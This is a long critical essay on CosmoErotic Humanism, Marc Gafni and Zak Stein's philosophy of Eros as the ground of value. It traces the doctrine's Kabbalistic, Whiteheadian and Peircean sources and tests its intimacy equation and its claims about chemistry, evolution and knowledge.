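# CosmoErotic Humanism: Marc Gafni's Metaphysics of Eros as the Ground of Value

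## Who developed the doctrine and which traditions it draws on

CosmoErotic Humanism is a contemporary philosophy which holds that value is a real feature of the universe and is older than life. Marc Gafni, an American writer and former rabbi, developed it with the educational theorist Zak Stein, the philosopher Ken Wilber and other colleagues. They argue that a single drive, which they call Eros, runs through all of evolution, from particles joining into atoms to people forming families and nations. They define Eros as a desire for deeper contact and larger wholes, with sexual desire as one of its many expressions. They also argue that humanity will probably not survive its present ecological and technological dangers unless it comes to share a story about the universe in which value is real.

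The authors see themselves as starting a movement on the scale of Existentialism or Romanticism. In *CosmoErotic Humanism*, an overview of the project, Gafni and Stein credit integral theory to Wilber and the theory of the "Unique Self", which treats each person as an irreducibly distinct expression of a larger whole, to Gafni. They credit the futurist Barbara Marx Hubbard with "conscious evolution", the idea that people can knowingly steer an evolutionary process already at work in them. They claim joint credit for anthro-ontology, their method of treating clarified human experience as evidence of what reality is like. The authors do not all draw on the same books to reach their conclusions, so it matters which of them is making a claim.

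### The people, the Center and the texts

Gafni, born in Massachusetts in 1960, studied at Orthodox Jewish schools in New York, worked as a rabbi in Florida and Israel, and hosted an Israeli television program. He earned a doctorate at Oxford in 2006 with a thesis on Mordechai Lainer of Izbica, a nineteenth-century master of Hasidism, a Jewish pietist movement from eastern Europe. Several women in the United States and Israel have accused Gafni of sexual assault, including one who said she was 13 at the time. After a New York Times story of December 2015, JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that he denied having been abusive and that he faced no charges. In *Love in a Time Between Worlds*, Stein (2018) writes that Gafni is the target of an "ongoing political smear campaign" in rabbinical and New Age circles.

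Stein holds a Harvard doctorate in education and studies how people develop and how to measure it. Wilber, the best known of the three, created integral theory, an attempt to combine the sciences, psychology and the contemplative traditions in one framework.

Their institution has changed its name twice. In *Infinite Intimate*, a 2025 published conversation with Stein and the process philosopher Matt Segall, Gafni said it began in 2010 as the Center for World Spirituality, became the Center for Integral Wisdom, and is now the Center for World Philosophy and Religion because the founders wanted religion "front and center". When it was the Center for Integral Wisdom, *A Spiritual Leader Gains Stature, Trailed by a Troubled Past*, the New York Times story (Oppenheimer, 2015), described Gafni as working to bring integral theory into the mainstream of the New Age. John Mackey, then co-chief executive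 of the grocery chain Whole Foods, co-chaired the Center's executive board at the time.

The doctrine grew out of Gafni's books. *Soul Prints* (2001) and *The Mystery of Love* (2003) were popular works on identity and eros. The two-volume *Radical Kabbalah* (2012) is a scholarly work, and Stein treats it as the source of Unique Self theory. Gafni then wrote *A Return to Eros* (2017) with Kristina Kincaid, whose background is in a body-centered therapy that goes back to the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich. It describes twelve "faces" of Eros, among them interiority, presence, desire, wholeness and uniqueness. Stein calls the book inspired and poetic writing that aims to change readers as well as convince them, though he insists that Gafni and Kincaid are making truth claims.

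Stein's 2018 article in *Integral Review* responds to *A Return to Eros* and places the worldview in its fullest academic context. He was co-president of the Center when he wrote it and counts himself among Gafni's colleagues, so the article carries little weight as an independent assessment.

*First Principles and First Values* followed in 2024 under the name David J. Temple, a pseudonym used mainly by Gafni and Stein, whom Wilber joined for this volume. The book consists of forty-two short propositions. Temple writes in *Introduction from the New Book on "First Principles & First Values"*, "We are not making our full arguments here". Those are to come in longer volumes. Readers can therefore see what the authors believe and how the beliefs fit together, but they have to look to the earlier writings and the traditions behind them for much of the support.

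### What Gafni reads and what Stein reads

Segall had grouped the philosophy with the work of Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician and scientist, and Friedrich Schelling, the German idealist. Gafni replied, "I don't read Peirce. I don't read Schelling." He said Stein reads them on behalf of the joint author. Gafni named three sources of his own. The most important is his inner experience, which he called a "visionary" interior world. The second is what he calls the Solomon lineage, a mystical tradition of reading the biblical Song of Songs that he and Stein have studied together for about fifteen years. The third is science, especially molecular biology and chemistry, which he reads "as texts of revelation".

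Stein's 2018 article cites a 2012 book by Gafni as having found Peirce's idea of evolutionary love prophetic, so Gafni knew of the idea by then, perhaps at second hand. Still, it seems that Gafni came to a universe of Eros through religious experience and Jewish texts, and that Stein connected it to a line of philosophers whom academic readers would recognize. If the link to Peirce turned out to be weak, that would damage Stein's case but hardly affect Gafni's.

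### From the Song of Songs to acosmic humanism

Kabbalah is the tradition of Jewish mysticism that took shape in medieval Provence and Spain. Its best-known branch describes God as infinite and hidden, and also as ten powers, some male and some female, whose union sustains the world. Gafni starts from an older source, Rabbi Akiva, who taught in Roman Judea in the decades around 100 CE. Rabbis were debating whether the Song of Songs, a cycle of love poems ascribed to King Solomon, counted as scripture. Akiva answered that all the writings are holy but the Song of Songs is the Holy of Holies.

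The phrase "Holy of Holies" names the innermost chamber of the Jerusalem Temple, which the Romans destroyed in 70 CE. The Bible describes the chamber as holding the ark, with two winged figures called cherubs on its cover, and says God spoke from between them. One passage in the Talmud has the cherubs embracing like a man and a woman. Rabbinic readers took the Song of Songs as an allegory of the love between God and Israel, and Kabbalists read it as love between the male and female powers within God.

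Gafni concludes from the image that desire lies at the center of reality, because the divine voice comes from between the intertwined cherubs. In his telling, a Holy of Holies of Eros replaced the lost chamber. He calls this lineage the first matrix of CosmoErotic Humanism. He turns love between God and a people, or between powers within God, into a property of everything that exists.

In his 2005 book *Kabbalah and Eros*, Moshe Idel, a historian of Jewish mysticism, describes several Kabbalistic models of eros that existed side by side. In one of the most influential, a married couple's union, under religious law, helps the male and female powers in God to unite. This supports Gafni's claim that Kabbalists gave eros a cosmic role. It gives less support to separating that role from marriage, religious commandments and Jewish communal life to make it the basis of a world philosophy.

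Gafni takes the idea of clarification from Isaac Luria, who taught in Safed in Ottoman Galilee until his death in 1572. In Luria's myth of creation, God withdraws to make room for a world and pours light into vessels too weak to hold it. The vessels shatter, and sparks of light fall among the shards. The human task is *birur*, Hebrew for sorting or clarifying. People separate the sparks from the husks around them through prayer, the commandments, and even eating with the right intention, and so help to repair the break.

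Gafni applies Luria's sorting to desire. He told Segall that for Luria the clarification of allurement is the fundamental moral act, and that it means distinguishing surface wants from what Lainer called the heart's deepest desire. Stein goes further, claiming that once people clear their yearning of grasping and illusion, what remains is the universe's own yearning, awake in them. Luria's sorting chiefly mends something broken, but Gafni adds an evolutionary idea of progress. He holds that a person can add a new quality to God, and speaks of "more God to come".

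Lainer, who died in 1854, matters most, since Gafni's thesis was about him. Hasidic teachers before him had already taught acosmism, the doctrine that only God truly exists and that the world's separateness is an appearance. Lainer concluded that free choice is an appearance too. According to an old rabbinic saying, everything is in the hands of heaven except the fear of heaven, but Lainer taught that the fear of heaven is also in God's hands. He still asked for effort, because he held that each person has a particular flaw and root and must work through *birur* to learn what God wills in their case. In his sermons, the biblical Joseph stands for obedience to fixed rules, while Judah stands for the person who looks to God afresh each time and may find that God's will differs from the letter of the law.

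Gafni's reading of acosmism, which he named acosmic humanism, keeps a place for the human being even though acosmism holds that only God exists. On this reading, a person's clarified will is God's will, and God acts through the individual's own distinct desire. Stein describes the later philosophy as this position "expanded into a comprehensive cosmo-erotic humanism", with evolution as the process in which human and divine action coincide.

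In *Hasidism on the Margin* (2003), Shaul Magid places the school that Lainer founded within medieval Jewish philosophy and Kabbalah, and concentrates on its messianism and its antinomianism, the idea that God's will can override religious law. The importance of the individual that Gafni finds in Lainer is present in the sermons, but so is a determinism that has largely disappeared from CosmoErotic Humanism. The title of Morris Faierstein's earlier book on Lainer, *All Is in the Hands of Heaven*, reflects that determinism. Temple writes that the whole movement "from quarks to culture" is full of creative freedom, which Lainer could not have said without a good deal of qualification, because he held that even piety was God's doing.

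The doctrine also draws on other traditions for its practices. Stein lists Tantra (the ritual and meditative schools of medieval India), Reich's therapy, and modern systems theory among the roots of *A Return to Eros*. He presents Tantra as cultivating sexual energy to spread it through the rest of life. Gafni has said since 2003 that the sexual "models the erotic, but it does not exhaust it".

### Wilber's holons

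The doctrine's picture of evolution comes largely from integral theory. Wilber took the word "holon" from the writer Arthur Koestler, who coined it in the 1960s for anything that is both a whole and a part, such as a cell, which has its own components and belongs to an organ. In *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* (1995), Wilber made holons the basic units of reality and gave each four tendencies. A holon keeps itself intact as a whole (agency) and fits in as a part (communion). It can also rise into something more complex (self-transcendence) or fall apart into its components (self-dissolution). Each new level "transcends and includes" the one before. For example, a molecule contains atoms and does things that atoms cannot. Wilber calls the upward drive Eros and pairs it with Agape, the movement by which the higher level embraces the lower.

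Temple keeps this structure. When particles form an atom, they continue to exist within it, so they unite without fusing, and a "dialectical dance" between allurement and autonomy takes the place of Wilber's communion and agency. But Temple gives intimacy a larger role than Wilber gave communion, which was one of his four tendencies. Intimacy, which Temple defines in a quasi-mathematical formula, is how the entire cosmos holds together in this account.

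The concept of Eros has also broadened. Stein told Segall that it "is also the distancing and the breaking", so it now includes what Wilber had divided among several tendencies. But a drive that accounts equally for things coming together and coming apart is little help in predicting which will happen.

Gafni recalled that he and Stein decided around 2014 to stop talking about consciousness and to talk instead about value, which they regard as at least as fundamental. Stein said that they still argue with Wilber over whether personhood, consciousness, value or Eros is most fundamental. Wilber's name alongside theirs on the 2024 book therefore does not imply that he agrees with them on this point.

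### Whitehead's prehension and the lure

Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician who turned to metaphysics late in life, thought the world is made of brief events rather than lasting bits of matter. Each event comes into being by taking account of other things, and he called each such act a "prehension." A prehension involves a subject, what the subject takes in, and how it does so. An event mostly prehends its immediate past, which gives the world its continuity. A prehension can also be negative, when an event excludes something. Prehension is seldom conscious. Segall explains that Whitehead thought even the simplest events feel, but reserved the word "consciousness" for high-grade experience that contrasts what is the case with what is not.

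Whitehead used prehension to describe the general relation by which things enter into one another, and the lure to explain how anything new happens. If events only inherited from their past, nothing new would ever happen. He therefore held that each event also feels possibilities relevant to its situation, which come from God and draw it toward some new way of being.

Temple merges prehension with the lure. The introduction to the 2024 book ascribes a "proto-desire" for larger unions to subatomic particles, and an endnote adds that Whitehead "called this 'prehension,' or the lure to creative emergence". This is wrong as a definition, because an event can prehend its past without wanting anything, and a negative prehension is closer to refusal than to allurement. The gloss has some basis, though, since Whitehead allowed events to prehend possibilities as well as past facts and saw a kind of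 appetite in that. The endnote's next sentence likens the idea to Luria's *teshuka*, a Hebrew word for longing, and describes it as a play of attraction and repulsion. Temple joins these three concepts from very different systems without arguing that they are the same.

Whitehead's *Adventures of Ideas* (1933) would have given the authors better support, since it uses the word Eros for a divine urge toward the realization of possibilities. His view of value is also close to theirs. Segall quotes him on "the value experience which is the very essence of the universe". The authors have good grounds for citing Whitehead in support of their view that value is a basic part of reality, but the claim that particles desire one another is their own addition.

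### Peirce's evolutionary love

Stein sees Whitehead as an heir of Peirce, and suggests that one of Peirce's manuscripts was "almost certainly in Whitehead's desk drawer for years". He connects them through Charles Hartshorne, who edited Peirce's papers and whom Stein calls Whitehead's best doctoral student. But Hartshorne finished his doctorate in 1923, the year before Whitehead arrived at Harvard, and later worked as Whitehead's assistant. Hartshorne and Whitehead were close enough to exchange ideas, but that is far from enough to show that Whitehead took his metaphysics from Peirce.

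Peirce matters more to Stein for his 1893 essay "Evolutionary Love", which distinguishes three ways evolution might work: chance variation, as in Darwin, mechanical necessity, and creative love. Peirce thought creative love was the deepest and the other two were lesser forms of it. He also objected on moral grounds to the doctrine that progress comes from every individual's greedy struggle against the rest. Stein summarizes Peirce's idea of creative love as a force in nature that unites and synthesizes, creating higher-order communion among parts. He calls the idea a "speculative guess" prompted by the sciences of Peirce's day, and says Gafni and Kincaid's Eros is "nearly identical" to it.

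On one point, Peirce is closer to the doctrine than Stein suggests. Peirce described love as a circular movement that sends created things out into independence and, in the same impulse, draws them into harmony. This is very close to the doctrine's idea of union without fusion, and to its view that Eros includes distance.

Peirce, however, distinguished the Greek *eros*, which he translated as "exuberance-love", from the *agape* of the Gospel of John, a cherishing love that helps another to grow, and he built his theory on agape. Agape extends even to what is hateful and warms it into something lovely. Stein jokes that Gafni and Kincaid would make Peirce blush by spelling out what his idea implies for sex. The more serious difference is that their Eros is primarily a desire for contact, felt by things that are drawn to each other, while Peirce's love is primarily a care for another's growth.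 Peirce has a place for attraction too, since he held that minds can take up a new idea through an immediate attraction to it.

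## What it means to say that reality is Eros

Gafni and Stein reach the claim that reality is Eros through several smaller claims, some much easier to accept than others. They begin with what is fundamental. Temple expects a modern reader to name time, space, matter, energy, motion and causality, and wants to add value and consciousness. Temple argues partly that physicists have already revised the list, by joining space to time and showing that matter and energy are equivalent. Temple also says that causality and motion do not apply at the subatomic level, which is an overstatement. Quantum mechanics limits what anyone can predict about a single particle, but physicists still calculate how its state changes and what changes it. Physicists also made their revisions because of measurements, and no measurement has indicated that value is fundamental.

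Adding consciousness has some support in academic philosophy, where panpsychism has serious defenders. Bertrand Russell argued in the 1920s that physicists describe what matter does and leave open what it is in itself. Panpsychists answer that matter has some very simple kind of experience. A similar view appears as "pan-interiority" in Temple's *Homo Amor Manifesto* (2025), a later book with the same forty-two propositions. Few academic panpsychists, however, would accept Gafni and Stein's claims about value.

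### From value to ErosValue

Stein told Segall that value is probably deeper than consciousness, because a mind is aware of what matters to it, and so value explains why there is awareness at all. He cited the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who think normativity, the capacity to get things right or wrong, is harder to explain than bare sentience. But Brandom traces normativity to creatures who give each other reasons in a shared language. On that account, normativity began with people, so it doesn't support the claim that value is older than life.

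Stein offers another argument in *Conversations with David J. Temple*, a podcast in which he, Gafni and Wilber develop the doctrine. Some structures last, others vanish, and many never appear. Biologists explain part of this by natural selection, and Stein extends the idea to physics, asking what the universe "values" when some things last and others don't. But if the universe values whatever lasts, then "valued" just means "lasting", and bacteria are more valued than human beings because they have existed for over three billion years longer. Stein and Gafni also claim that selection has gone wrong, since people now favor technologies that could destroy the biosphere, and that claim requires a measure of value other than survival.

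Gafni said that he and his collaborators used to call Eros a value of the cosmos, until they decided that separating the words was a mistake. They combined them into ErosValue, a term in which Eros is the highest value and the source of the others. *On Eros, Value and ErosValue* (Temple, 2026) calls the Field of Value an "involutionary given". Wilber describes involution as a descent that comes before evolution. Spirit empties itself into soul, then mind, then body, then matter, and the higher levels remain folded up inside the lower ones until evolution draws them out. This is why the authors expect to find value in a quark.

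On the Temple podcast, Wilber objected that his colleagues were using "value" both for particular values, such as beauty or goodness, and for the field from which everything arises. He asked whether that field was a real thing or "simply an abstraction of what they all have in common". Gafni called it a quality, and the two later agreed that everything is a value in the sense in which everything is a holon. But in that sense an instrument of torture is also a value, so calling something a value no longer helps anyone choose between things. Gafni also said, more modestly, that speaking of a Field of Value basically means rejecting reductive materialism, which many philosophers could do without seeing any Eros in the universe.

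In the same conversation, Gafni gave the equation for Eros as "the experience of radical aliveness, desiring ever-deeper contact and ever-greater wholeness". Wouter Torfs and Stephanie Valcke, in their foreword to *Homo Amor Manifesto*, quote a version in which Eros is a "force" that also yearns for more value and underlies the four forces of physics. An experience and a force are different things. A force underlying gravity and electromagnetism would be a subject for physics, but the authors propose no way to detect it.

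Eros is one of eleven principles to which the 2024 book gives equations. *First Principles and First Values*, an overview essay in the newsletter Pattern and Process that shares the book's title, lists them as uniqueness, Eros, intimacy, desire, relationship, evolution, harmony, personhood, freedom, story and integrity. Temple ranks them as "second-order" principles, below more abstract ones such as part and whole or interior and exterior. Each is supposed to be a principle because things organize themselves that way, and a value because they aim to. Some of this is less literal than it sounds. In a passage quoted in Pollock's reading notes of the same title, Temple denies that quarks tell stories and claims only that reality has a narrative arc, much as it has time and space.

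### The intimacy equation

Intimacy gets the fullest treatment of the eleven. Temple defines it as follows:

Intimacy = Shared Identity × [Relative] Otherness × Mutuality (Recognition + Feeling + Value + Purpose)

Temple's first example is a family. Its members share an identity because each sees belonging to the family as part of who they are. They remain different people, but their otherness is "relative" because it exists within that belonging. Recognition means that they pay attention to one another. Feeling means that I feel you and also feel you feeling me. Mutuality of value means that they care about the same things, and mutuality of purpose means that they work toward a common goal.

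Temple writes "This is not math" and calls the equations "suggestive", and nobody could put numbers into this one. The multiplication signs still make sense, because a product is zero when any factor is zero. Parents who treat a child as an extension of themselves leave no room for otherness, and siblings who want nothing to do with each other have lost their shared identity. Neither family is intimate, because intimacy needs both, which is what Temple means by union without fusion. The plus signs fit less well, because in a sum a lot of one thing makes up for the lack of another. A family with intense feeling and no common purpose could score as high as a balanced one, but Temple says that recognition and feeling are not enough for full intimacy.

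This is quite a good definition of closeness between people. Temple supports it with attachment theory, the study of children's bonds with their caregivers, and claims that an infant without loving attention will die even if it has food and warmth. That goes too far, since many children survived neglectful orphanages, often with lasting damage, but psychologists do widely agree that children need close bonds. The same equation runs into problems when it is applied to chemistry.

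### Water and helium

In Temple's account, a water molecule meets every condition. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom take on a shared identity as water and continue to exist within it. They recognize one another, in that they "choose" where to fit together. Their attraction is their mutual feeling, they share a field of "meaning and concern", and their purpose lies in what water can do. Temple insists that this description is literal, not poetic.

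Chemists explain the water molecule by energy. Oxygen has six electrons in its outer shell, which has room for eight, and each hydrogen atom has one. When the atoms share electrons, those electrons can spend time near two positive nuclei at once, and the total energy falls. The atoms release the difference and stay together until something supplies that much energy again. Chemists can correctly calculate the strength of the bonds and the angle between them, about 104.5 degrees, from the equations of quantum mechanics without including feeling in the calculation.

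Temple could reply that chemists describe the outside of the bond and the equation describes its inside. No experiment on water could rule that out. But Temple also claims that the "leading edges" of scientific research imply that particles recognize each other, and the endnote cites Whitehead and Luria instead of any such research. A second Pattern and Process essay, *A Threefold Cosmological Critique*, shares much of Temple's outlook but finds the physics unconvincing. It suggests that similarities between complex systems, such as organisms and societies, would be easier to defend.

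Helium is a harder test because two helium atoms do not form a chemical bond. When two atoms meet, their electrons can occupy a shared state of lower energy or one of higher energy, and each state holds at most two electrons. A pair of hydrogen atoms has two electrons, which both take the lower state, so the atoms bond. A pair of helium atoms has four, so two must go into the higher state, which raises the energy slightly more than the other two lower it. The remaining attraction is so weak that it holds the pair together only near absolute zero.

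The helium atoms are distinct, and they respond to each other by repelling at close range. If such a response counts as recognition and feeling in the intimacy equation, there is as much reason to call them intimate as there is to call the atoms in water intimate. If they lack intimacy because they form no molecule, then "intimacy" is another name for bonding and doesn't explain it. Temple writes that everything at every level "desires and moves toward greater intimacy", and helium does not fit that claim unless Eros also covers distance, as Stein says it does.

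Temple's claim that parts at every level of reality have "irreducible uniqueness" faces a difficulty, because physicists treat all electrons as exactly alike. The rule that limits each orbital to two electrons, which explains why helium stays apart from other atoms, depends on that sameness.

### Winding up and winding down

Gafni told Segall that the equation already applied three seconds after the Big Bang, when, he said, a proton, a neutron and an electron formed an atom. Atoms formed much later. Temple's date of 380,000 years is about right, but Temple adds that there was then no reason to expect an atom. The reason was that the expanding universe had cooled to roughly 3,000 degrees. Until around that time, radiation was hot enough to knock electrons away from nuclei as fast as they joined. The cooling determined when atoms formed, whether or not the particles had longed for one another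 all along.

Temple describes the birth of atoms as "contrary to the ostensible second law of thermodynamics", because the universe was winding up when it should have been winding down. Under the second law, the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not decrease. Order can still grow in one place if disorder grows at least as much elsewhere. An electron that settles into an atom gives off light, which carries entropy away. The Earth similarly takes in sunlight and radiates the energy back to space as a larger number of lower-energy photons. The growth of complexity is real and worth explaining, but it is consistent with the second law and so is not evidence of a drive that opposes that law.

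### Four big bangs and values that evolve

Temple describes evolution as "the progressive deepening of intimacy" and divides it into four "big bangs". The first produced matter, the second life and the third mind. The fourth is an awareness of cosmic unity, which Temple also describes as the passage from *Homo sapiens* to *Homo amor*, a new kind of human being who lives from love. This fourth stage is only beginning and remains a hope, so listing it with three past events makes it seem somewhat better established than it is.

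A passage that Pollock quotes describes evolution from outside as a progression from atom to amoeba to people, and from inside as "a yearning of some kind". On the origin of life, Temple cites the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. In Kauffman's model, a mixture of molecules becomes more diverse until enough of them speed up the reactions that make the others, and a self-sustaining network appears. Temple reads this as a formal account of intimacy. The model does show how a new whole can arise from relations among parts, but it relies only on catalysis and does not assume that molecules have desires.

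Evolution also doesn't always make life more complex. Tapeworms have lost the guts their ancestors had, and most organisms are still single cells. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that because life began near the least complexity possible, random change alone would produce some very complex creatures over time. The appearance of larger wholes is therefore not enough to establish a drive toward them, though there may be one.

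Temple holds that values are eternal and that they evolve, a position the book calls "Evolving Perennialism". Temple compares values to grammar, whose rules stay the same while speakers produce new sentences. The overview essay *First Principles and First Values* explains the idea through intimacy: atoms that form a molecule and people who form a family do very different things, but both join into a larger whole. Read this way, the position is coherent, because the general pattern is eternal while the forms it takes, and how well people understand them, evolve.

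The authors seem to want more than this, because Gafni also believes that people add something new to God and to value itself. If value itself changes, we need a standard for judging whether the new version is better than the old. If that standard is fixed, the deepest value does not evolve after all, and if it evolves too, we need another standard to judge it.

### How feelings add up, and whether a company has any

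If particles do feel, philosophers have to explain how a great many tiny feelings could make up one mind, which they call the combination problem. William James gave the classic illustration in 1890. He imagined giving each of twelve people one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each person thinks of their word, nobody has the thought of the whole sentence.

Temple's claim that a new whole arises when intimacy among the parts intensifies does not solve the problem. James's twelve people could be a devoted family, with every kind of mutuality in the equation, and there would still be twelve minds. Whitehead has a better answer. He thought that each new event unites the many that it prehends in a single experience of its own, which adds a new subject rather than combining old feelings into a bigger one. Critics can ask how this uniting happens, but his answer at least addresses the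 right question, which is how a new subject arises.

Whitehead also denied that every collection of feeling things feels something as a whole. A stone may consist of events that each have some dim experience, but the stone itself has none. Unlike a stone, an animal has one stream of experience that coordinates the rest. Wilber similarly separates individual holons, such as cells and dogs, from social holons, such as flocks and nations, and both from mere heaps. When a dog crosses the room, all of its cells go with it. No society controls its members like that, and in Wilber's view none has a single "I".

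This matters for companies, one of Temple's main examples. Temple writes that a company breaks down when its divisions form separate identities and treat each other as rivals, and that they need a shared identity and purpose, and "the capacity to feel each other". But a sales division is a social holon, and on Wilber's own theory the people in it feel things but the division itself does not. The advice still makes sense if it means that employees should understand and care about colleagues in other departments, but any manager could accept that without holding any view about atoms.

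The equation also shifts from describing nature to setting a standard for success. Temple uses it to describe how every atom already holds together, but a company can lack intimacy and ought to seek it. Torfs, whose company was voted the best place to work in Belgium ten years in a row, and Valcke write in *Homo Amor Manifesto* that they were moved to learn that a company is "chapter and verse in the Universe, a Love Story". This idea may well inspire a good employer, but it would apply equally to a close-knit and purposeful cartel, unless the shared purpose has to be good, and the equation has no term for whether it is.

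### Pseudo-Eros and the problem of evil

CosmoErotic Humanism can exclude the cartel by classing destructive, selfish drives as "pseudo-Eros". Gafni says on the Temple podcast that every First Principle has a counterfeit. Separateness, for example, is the counterfeit of uniqueness. He describes "anti-value" as a value cut off from all the others. Power is good in its place, but someone who pursues only power acts like a cancer, which harms the body and eventually itself. He thinks "life" and "choice" become destructive in the abortion debate when either side treats its value as the only one.

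*A Threefold Cosmological Critique* objects that this makes the principles good by definition. It compares them with two similar systems, by the cosmologist Brian Swimme and the cultural historian Richard Tarnas, in which each cosmic power can do harm as well as good. Temple places the harm outside the principle, so smothering closeness does not count as intimacy. The critic asks how anyone can tell real intimacy from fusion. The body's cells have given up much of their independence, which Temple counts as intimacy, but a person who did the same for a group would seem to have abandoned themselves. Gafni's idea of anti-value partly answers this, since it gives people a sign to look for, which is one value cut off from the rest. It does not settle disputes, because fanatics seldom believe they have cut a value off in this way.

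The same critic finds that the principles overlap. Intimacy, relationship and harmony look like three aspects of one process, which Swimme describes as a single power, allurement. It is hard to think of an event that would show harmony without intimacy or relationship, and if nobody can, the list has fewer than eleven distinct principles.

The critic also notes that the list has no separate principles for autonomy, order or competition, though stars, organisms and ecosystems all depend on boundaries and limits, and predators and prey shape each other by struggle. Gafni has since called both allurement and autonomy First Principles on the Temple podcast, Stein finds autonomy in the "otherness" of the intimacy equation, and Temple always described the list as partial. These points answer much of the objection about autonomy, which also partly overlaps with freedom and integrity. Competition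 still has no place except as a by-product of something else.

In a discussion of war, Stein told Segall that Eros includes breaking and distance. He argued that a philosophy of love has to take in the thinkers who saw conflict as a driver of the universe. Including breaking in Eros makes pseudo-Eros harder to identify, because destructiveness alone no longer distinguishes the two, and the theory needs another test.

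Suffering is the hardest case, and Gafni prefers protest to explanation. He told Segall that he once spent six months in a room in Jerusalem reading theodicies, which try to show why a good God or a good order would allow evil. He concluded that none can stand "in the face of burning children" and that trying to explain such suffering is obscene. He argues that a person can put God on trial only in a universe where love is real, since a valueless one would contain nothing to object to, and that the outrage itself is therefore a sign of value.

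This is an honest position, and more persuasive than most of what the authors say about atoms. But it only supports the claim that right and wrong are real. An atheist who believes that cruelty is truly wrong can be just as outraged by it, without having to explain why a loving universe permits it. Gafni still has to explain this because he has said that Eros drives everything.

Gafni describes evil as "a failure of intimacy", which fits murder and neglect but not disease. A virus infects a child when a protein on its surface binds selectively to a receptor on one of the child's cells. By the standard Temple applies to water, the protein and the receptor have recognized each other and formed a new whole, so the infection would count as intimacy rather than a failure of it.

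## How the authors claim to know that value is real

Gafni said on the podcast in 2026 that Temple's next book will be about how people know that value is real. He also tried out a definition of value as "irreducible rightness". He told Wilber that rightness covers the good, the true and the beautiful, since a proof, a kindness and a melody can all be right. Stein added that scientists depend on rightness too, because they judge theories to be better or worse.

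Stein's remark is a good opening argument against anyone who thinks there are only facts and no values. Such a person still believes that others ought to accept the facts when the evidence is good, and no instrument detects that "ought". But the norms of good reasoning may depend only on the existence of creatures who reason. To show that value is older than any creature, Gafni and Stein argue from the reality of love, from what people most deeply desire, and from what survives in evolution.

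### What the universe must be like for love to be real

Stein takes his method from Peirce, who thought that metaphysics rests on observation as much as astronomy does. The observations are of experiences so constant that nobody pays them attention. From such an experience, the philosopher works back to what the universe must be like for anyone to have it. Kant had argued in a similar way, from the orderliness of experience to the conditions that make it possible, and philosophers call such arguments transcendental. In his 2018 article, Stein credits Gafni and Kincaid with asking, "What must the universe be like for human love to be real?" Their argument comes to this:

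1. Human love is real, as anyone can find in their own experience.
2. Human love could be real only in a universe where Eros is a basic force.
3. So Eros is a basic force in the universe.

The conclusion follows, and few people would deny that love is real. The second premise needs support, and one of Stein's parallels suggests how much. The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar asked what the world must be like for science to work. Experimenters create conditions that rarely occur in nature, such as a near-perfect vacuum, and use the results to explain events outside the laboratory. That would make no sense if a law of nature were only a regular sequence of events, because the experimenters produced the sequence themselves. This gave Bhaskar a reason to reject that view, and he concluded that laws describe mechanisms that keep operating when nobody isolates them.

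The argument from love needs a similar reason why loving creatures could not exist in a universe without Eros. Love plainly requires creatures with feelings, memories and a need for one another, but it is hard to see why it requires anything more. Digestion is also real, and the universe must allow stomachs to exist, but nobody concludes from this that digestion is a cosmic force.

Stein may mean more by "real". If he means that loving someone is truly good, not just something people approve of, then there is at least one moral truth. That is a substantial conclusion, but a moral truth is not a physical force that pulls particles together. If he means that human love is an expression of a universal Eros, then the first premise already contains the conclusion, and anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the premise.

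Stein opens his article with a passage in which Freud sets Eros against an "equally immortal adversary", the death drive Thanatos. Hatred is also a familiar experience, and if human love requires a cosmic Eros, human hatred seems to require a cosmic Thanatos. Stein treats Thanatos as a distorted form of Eros, but a pessimist could just as easily call love a distortion of strife.

Peirce defended metaphysics by pointing out that scientists also believe in things nobody can see. His examples included gravity and the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Stein notes that the ether is now outdated and takes this to show that scientific concepts come and go. But physicists gave up the ether because experiments failed to find it and Einstein's theory didn't need it. It is hard to imagine Eros failing in a similar way, at least while the concept covers breaking apart as well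 as coming together.

In conversation with Segall, Stein offered a baby's desire for its mother as "deep embodied proof" that the universe runs on love. He is right that the desire is more than an opinion or a cultural habit. But John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, explained it by natural selection, since infants who stayed close to a caregiver were more likely to survive. Sea turtles are also products of the universe, and they hatch on a beach and get no care from their mothers. Stein's reasoning, applied to them, would suggest a less loving universe.

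### Anthro-ontology and the eye of value

Anthro-ontology extends this reasoning from love to human desire in general. Gafni told Segall that "need and desire disclose ontology", meaning that they show what is real. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. Human beings are part of the universe and came out of its evolution.
2. Whatever is deepest in them therefore shows what the universe is like.
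3. Their clarified desires are what is deepest in them.
4. So their clarified desires show what the universe is like.

The first premise is true and matters, because a complete account of the universe has to include the fact that it produced creatures with desires. The second doesn't follow from it, because part of the universe can have properties that the rest lacks. The Sun is hot and bright, for example, but most of the universe is cold and dark. The overview essay *First Principles and First Values* argues more cautiously that if humans continue cosmic evolution, and similar patterns recur at many scales, then describing nonhuman things in human terms is not always projection. That is reasonable, but it leaves open when such descriptions are projection.

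Temple's method is supposed to show that value is real. The 2024 book sets out seven steps that lead from a common-sense intuition to the claim that a principle is universal. The search begins with deep introspection before turning to parallels in other cultures and evidence from biology. The overview essay accepts these forms of inquiry but argues that the fixed order is too confining, since there are probably many paths to the same truths. Temple also names three forms of clarification: common sense, contemplation and transfiguration.

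The method starts with common sense. Temple lists eight "common-sense sacred axioms" that underlie modern life, including that it is good to love, that fairness is important and that effort is rewarded. Fairness does well on all three kinds of evidence. People feel its pull, every known society has some notion of it, and in some experiments capuchin monkeys have refused a reward when a neighbor got a better one. But the belief that effort is rewarded does nearly as well. Many people feel it to be true, proverbs in many languages repeat it, and animals work for food. Yet it is often false, as when people work hard for low pay. The method can show that a belief is deeply held, but people can share a belief that is useful and mistaken. Neither culture nor biology offers any evidence for claims about particles.

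Temple calls the faculty that perceives value the "eye of value". Gafni described it in a 2025 debate with Jim Rutt, a podcaster and former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research center. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 314*, Gafni named it alongside an eye of the senses and an eye of the mind. He compared it to what the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist calls value-ception, a direct perception of value. McGilchrist took the idea from Max Scheler, an early twentieth-century German philosopher who thought people feel the worth of things much as they see colors.

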